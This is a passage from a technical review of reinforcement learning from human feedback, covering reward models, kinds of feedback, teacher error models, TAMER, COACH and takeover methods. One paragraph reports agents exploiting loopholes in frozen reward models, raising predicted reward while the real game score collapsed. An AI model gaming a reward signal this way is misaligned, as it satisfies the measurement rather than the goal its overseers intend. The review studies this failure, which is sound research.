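This is close to Advise, in which a "right" label also multiplies the odds that an action is good, by C / (1 − C). The strongest positive advice with uncertainty u has the same effect on the odds as one label from a teacher with C = 1 / (1 + u). Complete uncertainty corresponds to C = 0.5, which leaves the odds unchanged, so Advise can represent it too. The newer method adds a separate level of uncertainty for each piece of advice.

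*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* tests the method on a frozen lake of 12×12 cells, a fifth of them holes. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and it has 10,000 attempts. Without advice, it succeeded 698 times on average over 30 runs. With advice, the averages were as follows:

| Uncertainty u | Equivalent C | Program advising on every cell | Person advising on 10% of cells | Person advising on 5% of cells |
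|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 9,900 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 9,686 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 7,974 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 5,094 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,503 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice from a person who commented on about 14 of the 144 cells helped almost as much as advice from a program that commented on all of them, as long as the advice was certain. When the uncertainty u was 0.6 or higher, the gains over no advice were not statistically significant, even where the average was several times higher than without advice. Results probably varied a lot between runs, since an agent that never finds the goal has nothing to learn from.

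The experiment varied only the stated confidence of the advice. The program and the person, who was one of the researchers, both knew the whole map. The table therefore shows what happens when a system gives too little weight to good advice, much like the test in which Advise underestimated C. An adviser who is certain and wrong would be a harder case for this method. At u = 0, the strongest negative advice reduces the probability of a step to zero. If that step is on the only route to the goal, the agent cannot reach the goal at the start of training.

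## Simulated teachers who train a reward model

The simulated teachers described so far needed to know the best action in every state, but nobody can list the best torque for every position of a walking robot's joints. Researchers can still simulate a teacher for such a task if they have a reward function. They hide this reward from the agent, use it in a program that judges clips of behaviour, and train a reward model on the judgements. At the end, they use the hidden reward to measure the agent's performance.

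### From judgements to a policy

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games in this way. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the system draws pairs of clips from the recordings. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
2. The teacher picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they cannot be compared. In the last case the system discards the pair.
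3. The system fits the reward model, a neural network, to all the judgements collected so far. The network predicts a reward for each moment, and a clip's predicted reward is the sum over its moments.
4. The policy trains on the predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces new behaviour to judge.

Fitting the model means minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the judgements. If the teacher gives scores, the usual choice is the squared error:

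loss = (1/n) Σ (v − r̂(ξ))²

Here v is the teacher's score for clip ξ, r̂(ξ) is the clip's predicted reward, and n is the number of clips. If the teacher compares clips, the system first turns the two predicted rewards into a probability P̂ with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then uses the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P̂(first preferred) + μ₂ log P̂(second preferred) ]

The weights (μ₁, μ₂) are (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Suppose the model predicts 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, so P̂ is 0.73 for the first. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. If the model instead predicts a gap of 5, the loss is 0.007 when the teacher agrees and 5.0 when they disagree. A wrong label therefore affects the model most when the model was confident and correct.

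This pipeline stores the teachers' judgements separately from the rewards they lead to, so an auditor can leave out one teacher's labels and refit the reward model. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that stores each judgement with its target, a timestamp and a user ID. But the reward at any given moment comes from a network trained on thousands of judgements, and nobody can trace it back to a particular one.

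### Reading every signal as a choice

The two losses cover scores and comparisons. To use other signals, a designer has to decide what they imply about the reward. Jeon and colleagues' formula treats any human signal as a noisy choice from a set of options, so the designer only has to specify the options the person had and a grounding function that turns each option into robot behaviour. For example, a push on a robot's arm has no reward of its own, so the grounding function maps it to the path the arm follows after the push, which can be given a reward.

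In the earlier example, a robot should reach a target without crossing a rug. In a comparison, the options are the two paths on the screen, and each path stands for itself. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken, so the formula sums over every possible path, and most systems have to approximate that sum. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. The grounding function bends the planned path smoothly through the new position and keeps both ends fixed. Every bent path still ends at the target, so the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the target.

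A correction can be read more simply as a comparison between the old path and the new one. This reading is safer if the person took the first improvement that came to mind, but it discards the information that they preferred this push to all others. Jeon and colleagues also treat pressing a "wrong" button as a choice of the expected path over the actual one, because people tend to judge an agent against what they expected of it.

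To combine signals of different kinds, the system multiplies their probabilities. Each kind can have its own reliability β.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

The broadest experimental comparison of these signals is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They wrote a program that gives six kinds of feedback based on the same hidden reward:

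| Feedback | What the program supplies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | An expert's clip, ranked above random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
| Correction | An expert's clip, ranked above the agent's clip from the same starting state | Cross-entropy |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | Squared error |
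| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters | Cross-entropy |

The experts were agents trained on the true reward. Six of the ten environments had simulated bodies that run, walk, hop or swim, one was a robot-arm task, and three were driving tasks. For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues used 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. They fitted a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent on it. They repeated this with five datasets and five random seeds.

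When the feedback had no errors, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did better in Swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, every kind produced agents much worse than those trained on the true reward.

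Metz and colleagues also checked how closely each reward model correlated with the true reward on clips left out of its training. The correlation was high for most kinds of feedback in the six body-control environments, but lower for corrections and demonstrations. The correlation was only weakly related to how well the agents performed. In Humanoid, agents performed nearly as well as the experts with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward, particularly the one based on demonstrations. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre.

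The theory of reward shaping offers one explanation. A potential-based bonus lowers the correlation but leaves the best policy unchanged. A model that has only learned to rank experts above random behaviour may also be wrong about everything in between and still lead the agent to improve. A high correlation on stored clips doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly score the behaviour a new agent discovers. Checking a reward model against held-out judgements is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent.

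Metz and colleagues next added noise to the feedback. For most kinds, they randomly shifted the underlying values before the program responded, so comparisons flipped mainly when two clips had similar values. For demonstrations, they distorted the recorded states and actions. Reward models based on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy. Those based on descriptions were more stable, and those based on demonstrations lost less because they were less accurate to begin with. The agents' performance often fell less than the reward models' accuracy, and moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise keeps the reward model from fitting small differences between nearly identical clips.

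Finally, they averaged the six reward models, with and without extra weight for the more certain ones. In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In an earlier HalfCheetah trial, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone, which suggests that one poor type can make a combination worse.

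### What equal numbers conceal

These results show that comparisons are not always the best way to train a reward model. They are weaker evidence about which kind of feedback a person should use, because the program's six kinds differ in ways that human feedback would not.

Descriptions had the largest advantage. A rating covers up to 50 steps, and the model has to infer which of them earned the score. A description gives the average reward for one kind of moment, so the program was in effect supplying the hidden reward at 10,000 points. A person would have to put a number on a cluster of similar joint positions and torques, which they probably couldn't do.

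The demonstrations and corrections were also unusually good. Four experts tried to continue from each saved state, and the program kept the attempt with the highest true reward if it beat the agent's own clip. A human teacher has no such filter, and few people could operate a simulated humanoid joint by joint. The comparisons were also easier than real ones because the program left out pairs with nearly equal rewards.

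Equal counts also ignore human time. Ibarz and colleagues put the yield of comparisons at a few hundred bits per hour of human work. At 300 comparisons an hour, 10,000 would take 33 hours. A rating needs one clip where a comparison needs two, while a demonstration needs someone to perform the task. When Metz and colleagues cut the amount of feedback, comparisons held up relatively well, and ratings and descriptions fell off noticeably. A project with a few hundred labels may therefore still do best with comparisons. (They worked out the rating scale and the clusters from the full dataset before cutting it, so the test may misjudge those two kinds.)

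The noise is the other weak point. The experimenter decides how much distortion in a demonstration is equivalent to a given amount in a rating, and the ranking by noise tolerance depends on that decision. Metz and colleagues accept that their noise may understate human error, since people also misclick and misunderstand. *RLHF-Blender* adds that the quality of feedback probably varies with the task, the stage of training, the teacher's knowledge and the effort required, whereas the program made the same kind of error throughout.

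### Which errors do the most harm

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, varied the kind of error instead of the kind of feedback. All their simulated teachers compare clips, and each differs from a perfect teacher in one respect:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and so errs mostly on close pairs |
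| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers, however large the gap |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Tying | Calls close pairs equal |
| Short-sighted | Counts each step 10% less than the one after it |

Two learning algorithms were tested on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, and often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. In the harder walking task, with a four-legged body, the skipping and tying teachers were more useful than the perfect one.

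The cross-entropy loss suggests why. A perfect teacher's choices reveal only the order of the clips, so training pushes the scores of even close pairs apart, while a tie keeps them together. Reversed answers also hide the size of the gap. If 10% of the answers to every question are wrong, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, whether the true gap is tiny or enormous. A teaching interface should therefore offer "equal" and "can't tell" buttons, which take almost no effort to add and spare people from guessing.

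Lee and colleagues trained the model towards 95% certainty instead of 100%, a standard remedy for wrong labels, but it helped only marginally. Choosing better pairs for the teacher to compare helped more. In the four-legged task, agents did best when the teacher compared pairs on which the model's predictions were uncertain, even though this led to more ties. But Ibarz and colleagues had found no benefit from a similar method in the video games and drew their clips at random.

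### How far to trust each kind of feedback

A system can also allow for a teacher's errors by choosing β well. Many systems leave β at 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave a simulated teacher a few known rewards, recorded its feedback, and picked the β that best explained that feedback. In small grid worlds, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β, and much better than leaving β at 1 when the teacher was unreliable.

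Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true reward makes option A worth 2 more than option B, and a rival candidate reward makes them equal. If the person picks A, the choice favours the true reward by a factor of 1.8 if we assume β = 1 and 2.0 if we assume β = 5, so assuming the higher value gains very little. If the person picks B by mistake, the choice favours the rival by a factor of 4 at β = 1 and 11,000 at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when in doubt.

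Griffith and colleagues, by contrast, recommended guessing high for Advise, probably because an Advise agent also receives the environment's reward, which can correct its overconfidence. An agent that trains on a reward model has no second source of reward to correct it.

Estimating β also helped with some teachers whose errors had a pattern, such as those who cared too little about the future or only about the most intense moments. It didn't help with teachers who were too optimistic about their luck, because no value of β makes random error look like that consistent bias.

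The most useful kind of feedback depended on the teacher's reliability, even when β was the same for all kinds. Demonstrations were most informative when β was high, and comparisons when it was low. Suppose a person can take 100 paths, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. At β = 1, they demonstrate the best path only 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% by chance, but pick it over a rival 73% of the time. At β = 10, they demonstrate it more than 99% of the time, and a single demonstration ranks it above the other 99 paths.

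Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved learning from their demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the system used the estimates to decide which kind of feedback to request. The calculation did not include how long each request takes.

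### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Several systems always learn a rough reward from demonstrations first, then refine it with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose between the two in grid worlds, and it chose the same order. However, their simulated teacher never made mistakes, and demonstrations are most informative when that is true.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a robot should learn from demonstrations before it asks questions. Their robot uses the demonstrations to assign a probability to each possible reward, then asks the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative, and stops when another answer would be worth less than the person's time. The questions also have to be ones people can answer. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles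 per hour would divide the possible rewards neatly, but people can't tell those speeds apart. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had found an earlier version of the method significantly more efficient in simulation than well-chosen comparisons alone.

Ghosal and colleagues object to a general rule of starting with demonstrations, but their position is compatible with that of Bıyık and colleagues. In the latter's method, the robot can adapt its questions to what it has already learned but doesn't choose what the person demonstrates, so if it is going to receive both, it should ask its questions last. This doesn't settle whether a clumsy demonstrator should spend time on demonstrations at all.

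In larger tasks such as the video games, the order can matter a lot. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because the clips showed nothing worth preferring. In Q\*bert, agents that started from demonstrations did better with 1,100 comparisons than agents without demonstrations did with 6,800. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator played badly.

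In the same experiments, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether agents would exploit flaws in a reward model by training new agents on frozen models from successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score fell sharply. When the teacher kept judging new clips, the exploits did not last, because they soon appeared in those clips and the teacher marked them down. Metz and colleagues used only frozen models, so loopholes may explain some of their weaker results.

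Most of these runs used a program as the teacher. When Ibarz and colleagues hired people to compare clips instead, the agents did better in one game, about as well in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators had tried to help by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to give those movements high rewards, and the agents got stuck repeating them.

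## Experiments with people as teachers

The annotators in the Atari games were responding to what they hoped an agent would do next. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, reports that other human teachers do the same. It cites experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which trainers used a button meant for judging actions to motivate the agent or to comment on actions they expected from it. Suppose an agent in the lava grid has just stepped down into cell 33, next to the lava, and the person presses "good" to urge it back up. A system that treats the press as feedback on the last action will count the step down as good. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for encouragement, people misused the first one less and the agents learned better.

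Unlike simulated teachers, people take time to respond and don't mean the same thing by every label, so researchers have had to work out what human feedback means before an agent can learn from it.

### Predicting a trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, and later turned its trainers into simulated teachers. A TAMER agent ignores any reward from the environment and takes the action for which it predicts the best feedback. It does not add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered where each action leads. It usually does not need random exploration either, because each punishment lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action looks better, and the agent then tries that one.

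To allow for slow reactions, TAMER divides the credit for each key press among recent steps according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one. In Mountain Car, a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a step has just ended when the trainer presses the key, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. If the trainer presses nothing, TAMER skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped giving feedback because they are satisfied.

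Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After they had practised on two agents, their third cleared about 66 lines a game by its third game. An agent that learned from the game's own reward needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

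Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car, where the results were closer. The TAMER agents stayed ahead of a Sarsa learner tuned for a quick start. They outperformed a second Sarsa learner, tuned for 20 episodes, only during the first five episodes. After that, the two performed about equally well. The agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second learner.

### Why an agent should not add up praise

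A TAMER agent has a discount factor of zero, so it considers only immediate reward. Looking further ahead normally helps a reinforcement learner, but *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) explains why it usually does harm when the reward comes from a person.

The trouble starts because people prefer to give praise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. The 46 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game. Thomaz and Breazeal had found that 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive reward in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

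With so much praise, the agent is likely to find a loop with positive total reward, like those described earlier. If the moves in it bring an average reward of 0.5 each and γ is 0.99, repeating the loop forever gives a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, whereas reaching the goal ends the praise.

Knox and Stone first tested this on recorded feedback from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They gave each trainer's predicted feedback to a learner as its reward and varied γ. All 19 learners got the worst possible score with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. Since these trainers had taught short-sighted agents, they might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents live in a 30-cell grid, with each agent using one of five values of γ. Success again fell as γ rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one profitable loop.

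The trainers adapted, but not enough to make up for the learning rule. When γ was 0.99 or higher, most gave more punishment than praise. In every group, the agents that never reached the goal had received the highest ratios of praise to punishment. One trainer with γ at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

Changing the task worked better. In a second version of the grid, an agent that reached the goal went back to the start and the task continued, so it could keep collecting praise. The correct route then also becomes a loop, and a trainer who praises every step of it makes it the most rewarding loop. Agents now learned well at every γ below 1. Those with γ at 0.99 also seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there, which helped when the grid changed. But the problem returned in agents that mostly updated the values of states near their current position,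 as larger tasks usually require.

### Praise as information

People might create reward loops because they don't notice them, or because they don't expect a learner to try to accumulate praise. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task to test these explanations. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid and should follow a path up and then right to a house, without entering the four garden tiles. After each move, the person chooses a response on a scale from −1 to +1, which runs from an electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to treats.

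A teacher who rewards each correct move creates a loop. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it began. Each time around, it earns four rewards, three for following the path and one for leaving the garden, and is penalized for only two steps on the garden tiles.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog. For 36 of the people, the responses along this loop added up to a positive total, and the average was +1.20. Most people thought the total mattered to dogs, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Only one person's feedback would have suited a learner that maximises reward.

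About 17 of the 39 teachers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog that maximises reward could keep collecting it by walking back and forth. The second group's feedback would also mislead Advise, because these teachers approve the same wrong steps every time.

People who judged 24 separate dogs had little chance to notice a loop. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days. Its moves followed a script, and it walked the loop on the last day. The loop's total was still positive for 24 of the 37 people, and the average was +0.67. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) repeated this with a dog that first did the task perfectly for seven days. The loop's average total then fell to +0.19, which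 was not significantly different from zero. So people do withdraw praise from a learner that has succeeded for long enough, but a real learner that exploits the loop will never succeed for that long.

The 2019 work also let the dog learn from the feedback, in three experiments with 180 people each. Some dogs maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but could reliably teach only the second kind to go into the house. The first kind kept collecting rewards on the path.

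Every kind of dog, including the reward maximisers, learned the task from a simulated teacher that punished wrong turns and gave a reward only for entering the house. The human teachers, however, did not reduce the rewards their dogs were exploiting, and in one experiment they gave slightly more reward to the dogs that planned ahead. This is compatible with the adaptation Knox and Stone saw, if people respond to a misbehaving learner by punishing more while still praising each correct step.

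### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

The shrinking praise suggests that people judge an action against what they have come to expect of the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, based an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

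A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the total reward to expect in state s if the agent follows its current policy.

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and nothing later depends on the choice. An agent that picks them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 1.5 on average, so the middle action has an advantage of +3.5 and deserves praise. Once the agent has improved to probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it gets 8.5 on average, so the same action has an advantage of −3.5 and deserves punishment. When the agent always picks the best action, the best action's advantage is zero and praise for it should stop.

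COACH's account therefore predicts rising standards like those of the rat trainer in the earlier example, whereas Advise treats them as inconsistency. The drifting scores that Ji and Chen found also fit COACH's account.

COACH changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where f is the feedback and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action. If the agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way (a softmax), praise raises the chosen action's score in proportion to 1 − π(a | s). Praise for an action with a probability of 0.2 therefore has 16 times the effect of praise for one with a probability of 0.95. This is useful because people's praise does not stop when the theory says it should. In Ho and colleagues' 2019 experiment, correct steps still earned about +0.43 after seven perfect days, but in COACH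 such leftover praise would change little.

To test the premise, MacGlashan and colleagues had people watch learners with preset good, average or bad behaviour. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people's feedback depended on the behaviour they had seen before. MacGlashan and colleagues also successfully used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, behaviours such as navigating and following. This shows that a trainer can use the method, but it doesn't test whether the advantage best describes untrained people's feedback.

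Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether people's feedback is an ordinary reward, a judgement of whether an action matches the behaviour they want, or even the advantage. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three. This matters because a designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give.

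### Several right answers, and silence

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with a simulated teacher. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues repeated the test with 26 people. Each person first played Pac-Man, then watched videos of games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man stood still after each move, so people had time to judge it. A learner then played 1,000 games using these labels, with C, their assumed consistency, set to 0.7.

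The simulated teacher, or oracle, labelled the same videos. It used one policy that always won and labelled every departure from it as bad. The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
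| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels were more useful than the oracle's on both boards, by 18 and 41 points. The published margins of error are too small, because they were calculated as if the 30 training runs on each person's labels were independent. But even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 people, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, which is still less than the human advantage on each board.

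The oracle did worse because Pac-Man can win in several ways. If the oracle's policy goes left around a wall, it marks going right as an error even when that also wins, whereas people accepted both. Griffith and colleagues had adjusted the rewards in their games to avoid this problem. The oracle was still useful where only one move would escape the ghost. The result shows that a simulated teacher can understate how well people teach if it recognises only one solution, but not that people judge better than a program that knows the value of every action.

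People gave no label on about 30% of the steps. Cederborg and colleagues separately varied what they told people silence would mean and how the learner interpreted it. Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful. But the learner did best when it treated silence as approval, even when people had been told that it meant the opposite.

The experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves, and they played better than chance. Labelling every move in the videos "good" worked significantly better than labelling every move "bad". A learner that treats silence as approval is therefore partly just imitating the experimenters, using the unlabelled steps as a demonstration. Its success doesn't show that people generally approve when they say nothing. With a beginner's games, the same rule would treat many bad moves as good.

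TAMER learns nothing from a trainer's silence, so it does not have to interpret it. This loses information but is safer when nobody knows whether the trainer is still watching. An auditor has the same difficulty when a log contains only key presses, because the auditor cannot tell whether someone watched and accepted a step or nobody saw it.

### Judging the last action or naming the next

The experiments described so far all used evaluative feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared it with action advice. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each taught one Mountain Car agent. Ten could agree or disagree with the agent's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next, and it always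 did so. Everyone had half a second per step to respond and could stop whenever they liked.

People's suggestions were about twice as accurate as their judgements, and people gave suggestions on almost twice the share of steps where they could respond. On average, 66% of the judgements were positive. An agent that is right two thirds of the time would deserve that much approval, so the figure need not indicate a bias towards praise, although Bignold and colleagues treat any share above half as a sign of one. The eight Tetris trainers who praised hopeless agents are better evidence of such a bias.

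Delay may explain the difference in accuracy. Suppose the car is rolling right and the agent wrongly accelerates left. The person presses "disagree" too late, so the system applies the press to the next action, which happens to be correct, and counts the judgement as an error. A late suggestion to accelerate right usually does no harm, because the best action is to accelerate in the direction of travel, which changes only when the car turns round.

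The locations of the errors support this. Wrong suggestions were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while wrong judgements followed no clear pattern. A rough calculation also fits. An untrained agent that chooses at random among its three actions (left, right and coasting) is right a third of the time. If delay attached every judgement to an unrelated action, a person who approves 66% of the time would be correct about 45% of the time (0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3). The "realistic" evaluations in Bignold and colleagues' simulations, which probably came from this trial, were right 48% of the time.

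However, careless judgements would produce the same figure, and the experiment did not vary the delay. One test would be to pause the agent after each action, as Cederborg and colleagues did. Another would be to apply each press to earlier steps. TAMER spreads it over several steps, and COACH shifts it back by a fixed amount of time. The right amount depends on the task and the trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, needed just over one second. If these simple corrections closed the gap in accuracy, the gap would be due to the interface rather than to judging itself.

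The trial also favoured suggestions because the experimenters told everyone the solution beforehand. An adviser could repeat it, while a judge had to watch the agent and compare its actions with the solution. Judges might do better than advisers on an unfamiliar task, where people can recognise a good result but don't know how to achieve it. Each person taught for only one episode, so the trial does not show whether judges would have improved with practice.

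Each group also had only ten people. Across both groups, each person gave input on only about nine steps on average, so one person's percentage can depend on a few key presses.

Bignold and colleagues set their threshold for statistical significance at p = 0.1146, citing the small sample. This is exactly the p-value they obtained when comparing how well people thought the agent followed their advice, so they can hardly have chosen it in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that difference is not significant, and neither is the finding that people gave suggestions at almost twice the rate (p = 0.1097). The difference in the number of steps with input is still significant (p = 0.037). The difference in accuracy is by far the clearest result, and the trial is reasonable evidence that beginners give more accurate suggestions than judgements when the task moves fast and they already know the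 answer.

### Frustration and effort

Accuracy is of little use if people stop teaching. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents by voice and answered questions about the experience after each one. The agents had to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent used the Advise algorithm to learn from critique such as "that's great", and the other took directions such as "left".

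The second agent used Krening and Feigh's own method. After receiving advice, the agent keeps moving in the suggested direction for a few steps before choosing its own actions again. It also stores the advice and follows it whenever it returns to the same states, unless the person has since given different advice.

People found the advice agent less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. They spent less time training it, and it earned more reward. The number of instructions did not differ significantly between the two agents, so giving fewer instructions does not explain the advantage. When people explained their frustration, they mentioned complicated instructions, slow responses, feeling powerless and not understanding the agent's choices, but not training time or reward.

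It is unclear how much of this was due to the advice itself. The advice agent always obeyed at once, while the critique agent only changed its probabilities. Krening and Feigh had earlier found that people get frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to be ignoring them. The critique agent also relied on a program trained on film reviews to classify sentences as positive or negative, whereas the advice agent needed to recognise only four words. A fairer comparison would use a critique agent that visibly responds to feedback.

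Constant obedience also has a drawback. The advice agent never uses its own experience to overrule a stored instruction, so a mistaken instruction stays in force until the person notices and corrects it. Bignold and colleagues' simulations, in which stored advice did lasting harm unless it faded, suggest this could matter a lot on longer tasks. Krening and Feigh accept the risk because they want people to be able to choose how the agent does the task. In their simulations, four instructions were enough to get the agent around the radiation in 12 steps, although the shortest route took 10.

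The same simulations show that testing with a simulated teacher can give the wrong idea of how much effort a person needs to make. When the simulated teacher gave advice on a random 20% of steps, an agent that followed each instruction for five steps learned a worse policy than one that followed it for a single step. It kept walking into walls, and the teacher often gave no correction. A person would have corrected it immediately, and people who give little advice tend to save it for the moments that matter. A designer who relied on the simulation alone would have rejected the five-step setting, which lets people say "down, right" instead of repeating each word five times.

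Asking people for more input can also make it worse. Bignold and colleagues cite a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a learner kept asking its teachers questions. Some teachers reported that they had started to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. Methods that select the most informative question usually assume that the tenth answer will be as careful as the first. A designer using a stopping rule like that of Bıyık and colleagues would still have to measure how quickly the answers deteriorate.

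## Robots and vehicles that a person can take over

Someone with a second set of controls for a robot or a car can leave it alone while it does well and take over when it does badly. They have to keep watching, but they don't have to judge or advise on every step. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A policy first learns from recorded demonstrations and then controls the real machine. When it makes a mistake, a person takes over and shows it what to do. The system stores that stretch of behaviour, updates the policy and lets it try again. As in DAgger, the training data then include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

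Suppose a car drives itself for 40 steps while drifting towards a parked van. At step 41 the driver takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane over the next 20 steps, and lets go. The driver's 20 actions show how to recover from the drift. The timing of the takeover shows when the driver would no longer accept what the car was doing. The first 40 steps were acceptable enough that the driver didn't intervene, though the last few were probably bad. Takeover methods differ in which of this information they use, and in whether they also have a reward for the task.

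### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

In the original DAgger, the expert supplies the right action as a label while the learner steers, or a weighted random choice decides at every step which of them has control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this works better when the expert is a program than when it is a person. Drivers need to feel the car respond to what they do. If it responds only some of the time, they perceive lag and may overcorrect, which makes their labels worse.

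In the human-gated version, the person decides when to take control and when to hand it back. The system adds the person's actions during these periods to the training data, discards everything the learner did by itself, and retrains the policy by supervised learning.

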